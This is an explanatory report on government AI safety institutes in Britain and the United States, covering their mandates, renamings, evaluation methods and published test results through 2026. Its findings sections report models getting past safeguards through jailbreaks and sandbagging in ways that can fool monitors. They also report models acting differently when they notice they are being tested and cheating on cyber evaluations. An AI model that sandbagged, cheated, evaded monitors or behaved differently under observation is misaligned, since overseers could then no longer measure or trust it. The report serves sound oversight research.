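# Government AI safety institutes as a source of evidence for policy

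## Why governments founded AI testing institutes, and what changed with their names

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models and tells officials, and sometimes the public, what it finds. The United States and Britain founded the first two. The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, and Britain published the founding paper for its own the next day, during the AI safety summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park. Other governments followed, and nine countries and the European Union now work together in an international network.

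These bodies study frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests). In pre-deployment testing, a developer lets an institute run evaluations before a model's release. Evaluations mostly produce capability evidence, meaning results that show what a model can do. This is an unusual basis for policy. Safety rules for cars and medicines have largely grown out of records of harm. A minister who relies on test scores has to argue about whether the danger is real, which a minister with a list of casualties doesn't have to do.

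Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, and so has the network. The British one (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, which is part of the standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took a third name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Some observers concluded that the governments had given up on safety, while others concluded that only the names had changed. Comparing the institutes' official lists of functions with the reasons governments founded them settles much of that dispute.

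### The British case for testing by the state

The fullest statement of those reasons is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the release of ChatGPT had been "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. That aim is modest in one way, since a government could achieve it without acting on what it learned.

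The argument for the institutes starts from the state of testing in 2023, when only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models and most of the work took place inside the companies that had built them. The companies' safety research followed no common standard, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. A minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help with a cyberattack had to trust the developer or wait to see what happened. The government's remedy was outside evaluation "independent of commercial pressures".

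Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would help somebody make one, a tester has to know how to make nerve agents, including the parts that states keep classified. The government therefore reasoned that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that such tests could have "legal ramifications for private actors". The need for classified knowledge is probably the best part of the case, because companies could not remove it by being more open. It also makes it harder to keep the same paper's promise of "publicly accountable evaluations", because a government will find it hardest to publish the results of the tests that only it can run.

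The UK government hoped that all this would act as "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". It acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that safeguards worked. The institute's possible research projects included the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate a system. A test shows what testers managed to get a model to do with the time and tools they had, and someone more patient may get it to do more. A worrying result therefore gives a government fairly definite evidence, much more so than a reassuring one.

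The government was just as explicit about the limits on the institute's powers. The institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation or be responsible for decisions to release a model. It did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests. It also had no legal right of access. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament gave it powers. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, but the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. A company that withheld a model, or released one despite a bad result, would have faced no penalty from the institute.

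The paper set out four areas for early evaluations. One was "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both legitimate work and crime. These covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, and mass disinformation. Another was AI's effect on society, including bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm and trust in institutions. The institute would also attack safeguards to see whether they held, and look for signs of loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to attempts to intervene.

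The department had only one AI researcher to do this when Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and plans for an office in San Francisco. It had tested one frontier model before release and made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. The money came from an initial £100 million for the taskforce. The UK government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. It also promised priority use of public supercomputers, which matters because running a large model through thousands of test questions takes a lot of computing power.

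### The American institute and the Network

The Biden administration placed the American institute within NIST two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's planned areas of work as standards for model safety and testing, practices for evaluating and reducing risks, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination, and privacy-preserving AI. As in Britain, the institute had no basis in statute, which left it vulnerable to the next president's decisions.

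In its first year the institute gathered a consortium of about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to the companies' models "prior to and following their public release", as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force. Both governments could now see some models before the public did because developers had agreed to it.

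Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had meanwhile signed an agreement in April 2024 for the two institutes to work together on testing, standards and research. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Raimondo also announced a global network of institutes that would first meet in the San Francisco area, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work there in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park a year earlier, is not a member.

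The Network produces joint tests and shared guidance on how to test. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its trained parameters and run it). They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent things when answering from a supplied text, and its performance in different languages. The purpose was to practise measuring, on a model that was already public and topics that were not alarming. If two institutes put the same questions to the same model and get different scores, neither can present its score to a minister as fact. Later exercises covered more languages and then agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The members also agreed a statement on risk assessment, but its principles, such as transparency and reproducibility, are so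 general that probably no member had to change much to meet them.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the 2024 election, announced the first name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle said in the same release that its work "won't change".

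Those last two statements are hard to reconcile. The 2023 plan named bias and discrimination as subjects for evaluation, so dropping them was a change. Freedom of speech was never on the 2023 list, so dropping it removed nothing from the plan. The closest subject in the plan was disinformation.

In 2023 the government had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and "AI safety" as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, nerve agents and fraud are safety subjects. The new name instead used "security" as police and soldiers do, and most of the old "safety" work could continue under it.

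Critics still saw the change as a loss. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which the group considers inherently risky. One critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" at the exclusion of bias and warned that a range of harms to people and society might go unaddressed.

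Kyle (2025) answered part of this ten days after the speech, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The department would keep responsibility for bias, through a competition for technical remedies and work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that AI is fit for use. Neither, as Kyle described them, involves testing frontier models for bias, so no part of government seems to be responsible for that testing any more. But Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not afford to ignore this. So loss of control was still in the mandate, although the press release had left it out.

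The institute's later work is better evidence than either document. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) gives the director's account of the first year under the new name. The institute also published its Frontier AI Trends Report at the end of that year. The table compares the director's account with the 2023 plan.

| Area in the 2023 plan | Official statements, February 2025 | Work in 2025, from Beaumont |
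| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-use capabilities | At the centre, along with fraud and child sexual abuse | Cyber, chemical and biological tests |
| Effects on society | No focus on bias or freedom of speech; little about the rest | A study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants |
| Safeguards | No separate mention | Biosecurity attacks on safeguards, with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Loss of control | In Kyle's letter, not in the press release | A benchmark for self-replication; methods to detect sandbagging |

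Sandbagging, when a model hides its abilities during a test, is one of the institute's subjects furthest from ordinary crime-fighting, and it is central to whether evaluations can warn of danger. The list partly reflects the old institute's plans, since a study with 76,000 participants was probably under way before February 2025. But late in the year the institute also agreed a new research partnership with Google DeepMind, which covers the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, the emotional and social side of how models treat people, and the effects of AI on the economy. The last two would not normally count as national security. Critics were right that the institute dropped bias in frontier models as a subject, but this record makes it hard to argue that Britain abandoned safety research.

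### A larger change in Washington

The American change, on 3 June 2025, went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which had no power to regulate and relied on non-binding agreements for access to models. Despite this complaint, national security became the main theme of the new mandate.

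The release lists six functions. The centre continues to write guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Those evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list drops content authentication, algorithmic discrimination and privacy, which were all part of the plan in 2023, and adds tasks about foreign rivals. The centre compares American and "adversary" systems, assesses the state of international competition, and searches rivals' models for covert malicious behaviour and for backdoors, which are hidden ways of getting a system to misbehave. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

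Observers disagreed about how much the rebranding changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, likewise described the core mission as unchanged under the new name. Carvao (2025), by contrast, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

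FedScoop and Carvao were mostly looking at different parts of the list. FedScoop was right about testing and contact with industry, and the survival of that work is significant because President Trump had repealed the Biden order on AI and the institute could easily have ended too. Carvao was right about purpose. A body that compares American and Chinese models, and whose mandate includes defending American industry abroad, has a stake in the result. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it gives readers more reason to want the centre to publish its methods.

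The American examples of demonstrable risk do not include loss of control, but some closely related research continued. On its research blog, the centre has published work on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, a problem that arises from a model's own behaviour rather than from a foreign adversary.

### "Measurement", then "Super Intelligence"

By the end of 2025, neither the British nor the American member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was still called a safety institute. After a meeting in San Diego that December, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change was meant to help the science of measurement "keep pace with the technology's development". All ten members stayed, and Britain became coordinator.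 The new name describes the Network's work better, since it had compared methods of measurement from its first exercise. It also commits the members to less, because a government can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing that the model is dangerous.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This latest American name change had nothing to do with testing. The reason was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses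 the best human minds in nearly every field. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order instead applies the term to whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump's order on frontier models, from June of the same year, still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

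By late November the centre at NIST was calling itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six functions as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of two mentions of a NIST laboratory. The view that only the label changed is correct in this case. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. The British paper of 2023 had put the same subject first in its list of properties to test, describing it as whether a model could "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker".

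## The UK institute's first published findings, 2024 and 2025

The British institute released its first test results in May 2024 and had tested more than 30 models by the autumn of 2025. Outsiders know this work mainly from four publications: results on five unnamed models, two joint reports with the American institute, and a trends report that pools two years of testing. These publications describe their methods fairly openly but give much less information about which company's model did what.

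### How a model becomes a test result

The institute can't test every model, so it picks those it thinks are most likely to have harmful abilities. In an early statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) named two clues: the computing power used to train a model and how widely available it would be. The developer then lets the testers send requests to the model through a software connection. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers sometimes get access before release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one.

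According to the joint technical report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff ran the tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults that were limiting the model's performance, and fixed the prompts and tools before running the full set. Many of the tests were agent tasks, in which the testers' software sends the model a task description and a list of tools. The model answers with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of turns.

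Most of the hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break into a test system to retrieve a hidden string. Scoring them takes little judgement, because the string is either right or wrong. Experts rate each task by the experience a person would need: "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer), "apprentice" (one to three years in security), "practitioner" (three to ten years) or "expert". The scale has two higher levels for the skills of nation states, but the institute had no tasks at those levels in 2024.

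A model can fail a task and then solve it on the next try, so testers repeat each task, usually ten times. The 2024 reports count a hacking task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, but an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked can also keep trying. The Trends Report instead averages over the ten attempts, so its percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

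In both joint tests, the institutes gave the developer their findings before it released the model, and published them afterwards. The UK institute publishes only a selection of its results and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Since it is part of the technology department, officials can presumably see a good deal of unpublished material.

### Five models named after colours

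*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which contains the AI Security Institute's first results, covers five models called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute tested them in April 2024 and noted at the time that all five were already in public use, so the results could not have warned anybody before the models were released.

The models' hacking ability gave little cause for concern. Testers gave the models 83 challenges written for high-school students and 12 written for university students. The best models solved more than half of the high-school set but made almost no progress on the university set. Both sets were public, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. The institute therefore wrote ten private challenges as a check, and the models did about as well on those.

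In chemistry and biology, most of the models matched people with PhDs or similar experience on more than 600 private questions, even though the people could search the web and spend up to an hour on each one. The comparison is limited because only two or three experts answered each question in three of the four subject areas. Another model graded the answers. It almost never passed an answer that human graders had failed, but it agreed with them much less about which answers were partly right. Working as agents, two models completed 20 to 40% of the software tasks that would take an engineer less than an hour, and none of the longer ones.

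Safeguards were the weakest area tested. When testers asked harmful questions without any attack, most models usually refused, though Green complied with up to 28% of one set. Under simple attacks, all four models in this part of the exercise complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. The institute also tried the attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. It gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but someone deciding whether to use one of the five could not tell which was Green.

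### The argument over access

At the Bletchley Park summit, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic agreed that governments would test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. Six months later, the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models, which, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", Computer Weekly reported. The committee's own press release, carried by Wired-GOV, limits the concern to "some developers' models". The MPs asked the government which models the institute had been unable to access, and why.

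The government's reply appeared in January 2025, after a change of government, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Another law firm, Wiggin, reported that the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and keep seeking access agreements. But the statute was meant to strengthen the institute's role in "voluntary collaboration", so it would not clearly have required anyone to hand over a model.

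The MPs' doubts were understandable in May 2024. The institute had said in February that it had begun testing models before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, but the results it published in May covered only models already in public use. By October the institute was writing of "several pre-deployment tests", and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed one of them. The underlying weakness remained a year later, when a minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described testing as voluntary in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Campaigners worried that Google DeepMind was breaking its promises in the way it released new models, according to Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*.

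In January 2026 Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which companies cooperated and which refused, which removes much of the embarrassment that might make a voluntary system work.

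### Two joint tests with the Americans

The two joint tests of late 2024 are the most informative early results because they name the models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, 13 days after o1's release. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones.

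| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model (November) | o1 | Best comparison model (December) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The November tests included only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% is five tasks against four. A month later, the same Sonnet was the comparison model for o1 and scored 46%, or six tasks out of 13. The testers had changed a prompt in the meantime, and one task had dropped out of the category. A minister shown the two figures without that explanation might think the model had got better at hacking.

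The clearest advance was o1's performance on the American challenges. It solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. The version tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers patched these faults as best they could, but a version without them might have scored higher.

The British testers also tried helping Sonnet, because a real attacker would work alongside the model. On one hard task it found two of the three weaknesses by itself but could not exploit the third even with hints. An official can probably learn more about the danger from that result than from a percentage. Both institutes could routinely get around the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested. Only the American biology results are public, because the British institute withheld its own both times.

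### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report of December 2025 pools the institute's tests of frontier models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most of its charts track the best score achieved so far, and they use human experts' performance as the baseline where the institute had measured it.

The best models solved under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025, one model became the first to complete an expert-level task. The AI Security Institute also asked experts how long each task would take a person. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. Models did worse at multi-step attacks on a simulated network, called a cyber range. They increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages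 but rarely the other two. By spring 2026, the institute was reporting a faster doubling rate, and Claude Mythos Preview had done far better on multi-step attacks.

The chemistry and biology results are harder to dismiss than those of 2024 because some measure what people can do with a model's help. People without scientific training wrote plans for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute tested selected model-written protocols in a laboratory to check its marking scheme. On written biology questions, experts with PhDs averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that. The models still could not design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

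The main figure for autonomy is models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour, which rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The institute also tests the individual skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 such tasks, the best score rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tasks are simplified, and models were weakest at the late stages, where a copy has to install itself and keep running.

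For the report's safeguards section, testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. With one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method. With another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The requests concerned biological misuse, which is among the areas developers defend best. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on other recent systems, and the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

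The 40-fold figure compares two systems that the institute doesn't name, so it does not establish a trend. If one company made both, it improved a great deal in six months, but if two companies did, the figure may only show that one was more careful than the other. Elsewhere in the report, anonymity also prevents readers from finding out whose safeguards gave way to basic attacks, or checking a developer's account of its own model against the government's. Charts of the best score so far also don't show how far behind the other models were.

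The institute says it withheld the models' names because it wants to show trends, not rank companies. Another reason may be that a company embarrassed by published results could stop sharing its models, though cooperation continued after the joint tests named two models. In 2026 the institute resumed naming models in its cyber results.

### Scores that come out too low or too high

The 2024 tests cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so they may understate what a determined user could achieve. The main limit is the token budget, which caps how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write during a test. In May 2024 it was 300,000 tokens for short agent tasks and 10 million for long ones. A limit on the number of messages has a similar effect. In the American hacking tests, o1 kept solving new challenges as this limit rose towards 100 messages, after the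 other models had mostly levelled off (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Two weeks of work on the software around one model also raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points, and the best version needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach the same success rate as an unimproved one. In 2026, a study by the AI Security Institute and the company Irregular found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. Another study by the institute that year found that raising the token limit also changes how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. The institute's remedy is to use more compute, though it's hard to know how much is enough. It has released a tool that directs extra runs to the tasks where the result is still uncertain.

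Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also make a score too low. Models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The institute mainly tries to catch it with monitors that read a model's output and written reasoning, and with probes that check its internal activity for signs of deception. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. A search of more than 2,700 records of past tests found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search could have missed a model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently.

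Cheating mostly inflates scores, because a model that gets the answer by a route the testers did not intend earns credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is unclear how much cheating inflated the 2024 and 2025 scores, since the models tested then were weaker and may have had fewer ways to cheat. Cheating can't be detected from a final score, so someone has to examine what the model did step by step. The institute has published two tools that help with this, Inspect Scout and Transect, but neither prevents cheating.

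### What the government did with the findings

The UK government set out its plans for these results in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It promised that the Trends Report "will be used to inform policy decisions" and to guide work with developers. The factsheet also described cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre, flexible regulation and research funding, but did not connect any of these to a particular test result. As for the funding, by February 2026 the Alignment Project, a research programme backed by the government and outside partners, had £27 million and its first 60 projects, but that money might well have been spent without the tests.

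The documented use of the findings is narrower. The institute shared them with developers, with all five in May 2024 and with Anthropic and OpenAI before they released Sonnet and o1. NIST's accounts of the two joint tests mention no change that either company made as a result. Any effect is most likely to be in safeguards, where the institute partly credits recent progress to companies that find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Its own testers find such jailbreaks and work with the companies to fix them. But the Trends Report doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the institute had helped fix the system that resisted jailbreaking for seven hours.

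## What the British government did after the 2026 tests of Claude Mythos

It is hard to name a decision that the British government made because of a test result in 2024 or 2025. The 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are a better example of a test result influencing the government. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave only about 50 companies access, officially for safety reasons. The institute published its evaluation on 13 April, and two days later two ministers cited the finding in an open letter to business leaders.

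### What the institute measured

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. The institute described this result as continued improvement and saw a larger advance on "The Last Ones", a cyber range where the model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

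The model completed the range in three of ten attempts, too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result is compatible with a model that nearly always fails and with one that succeeds about two times in three. If the true rate were 7%, about one in 40 such experiments would still produce three or more successes, and if it were 65%, about the same share would produce three or fewer.

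In May the institute reported that a later version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The table compares both versions with Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | 95% interval for the true rate | Second range, "Cooling Tower" |
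| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |

The intervals overlap a great deal. If the two Mythos versions' nine successes were randomly distributed among their 20 attempts, a gap of three or more between the versions would occur about 37% of the time. It is also uncertain, based on completions alone, whether the April version was better than Opus 4.6.

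The average number of steps completed gives partial credit for failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Much of that gap comes from Mythos Preview's three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The older model never completed the range, but it was already getting halfway on average, and an attacker with some skill could presumably take over from there. Calling Mythos Preview the "first model to complete the range" therefore makes the change sound more abrupt than it was.

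Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, so it partly tests whether the skill carries over to a different kind of target. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about how it would handle industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to solve the range. That result and the rise from three completions to six on the other range together make a real improvement much more likely than either would alone.

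Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended" company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the test's token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

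### Three descriptions of one finding

The institute called Mythos Preview "a step up" from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. On 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote in their letter *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. On 21 April, the communications regulator, Ofcom, sent operators of essential services a letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), which said that, according to the institute, the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

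Neither "substantially" nor "incrementally" comes from the institute's post. The capture-the-flag results there give some support to "incrementally", since they continued an existing trend, and the range result gives some support to "substantially", since it was a bigger jump. But a telecoms executive who received both letters within a week would have had good reason to ask which was right. Black then calls the result "a clear escalation in capability", which doesn't resolve the difference. It may just be careless drafting, and it had little practical effect because the precautions requested in both letters were much the same.

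The ministers also wrote in their letter that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's estimate in February had been 4.7 months, as The Decoder reported, and in September the AI minister told Parliament it was five. The difference matters because doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year, while doubling every five months means about a fivefold one. The ministers also left out that the institute had measured only the length of the tasks that models can complete in what it calls a "narrow cyber suite". A reader of the letter could easily think that AI in general was getting twice as good every four months. By May the newest models had outgrown that suite, and it was unclear whether they had set a new trend or made a single jump.

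### Letters, money and foreign interest

Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), including by signing up to its free warning service. They acknowledged that the government recommends the same measures against ordinary attacks. Ministers gave the advice more urgently because of the test, but the advice itself hardly changed. That seems reasonable given how uncertain the result is, because updating software and keeping backups is worthwhile whether the true success rate is 7% or 65%.

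Ofcom's letter had more force because its recipients already have legal security duties. Black told them to assess and address the risks from frontier models, and said Ofcom would contact them about their progress. Of the documented responses to the evaluation, this is the closest to a regulator acting on a test result.

The funding is harder to connect to the tests. In its May newsletter, the technology department announced £90 million for cyber resilience and invited firms to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge (DSIT, 2026). A larger package followed in October. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it included an additional £120 million for the institute, more than the £100 million that had launched its predecessor, as well as £60 million for a national system of AI-assisted cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look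 for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Treasury justified the package by the general threat from AI and did not cite a particular evaluation. The Mythos result probably helped the institute's case for funding, but nobody has shown that the government would have spent less without it.

The government also used AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers could exploit them, drawing on the same abilities that the institute had been measuring. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 participating departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced an urgent extension of the work.

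The evaluation also raised the institute's standing abroad. Two weeks after it appeared, Kendall told reporters that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners in a field that the United States and China dominate. The institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June, though either might have happened without the evaluation.

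### What the institute added to Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic had already said publicly that its model was unusually good at hacking. Some critics thought the restrictions on access were overblown or a publicity exercise, and the company's own tests could not settle that. The institute does not sell models, and it had run the same tests on models from several companies. Within about three weeks it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones. This mattered for policy because Anthropic's restrictions could limit only the use of its own model. The institute also published the caveat about undefended networks, which ministers and Ofcom both left out of their letters.

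The institute's ranges mainly test whether a model can exploit software flaws, since a model that spots a weakness but can't use it gets no further. Anthropic's most striking claim was about finding flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the company's work on attacking its own models, said that in a few weeks partners had used Mythos Preview to find "many thousands" of flaws that they estimated to be serious. The institute did not check this claim in its evaluation. The security firm XBOW tested the model's ability to find flaws, using a team of ten experts, and The Decoder summarised the results. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better and cost less. A minister who wanted to know whether Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous would have needed XBOW's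 comparison as well as the institute's.

The institute confirmed about half of Anthropic's case within a week. The speed was probably its most useful contribution, because it let Kendall and Jarvis present the warning as the government's own finding when the main alternative was to rely on Anthropic's word.

### The testing incident of July 2026

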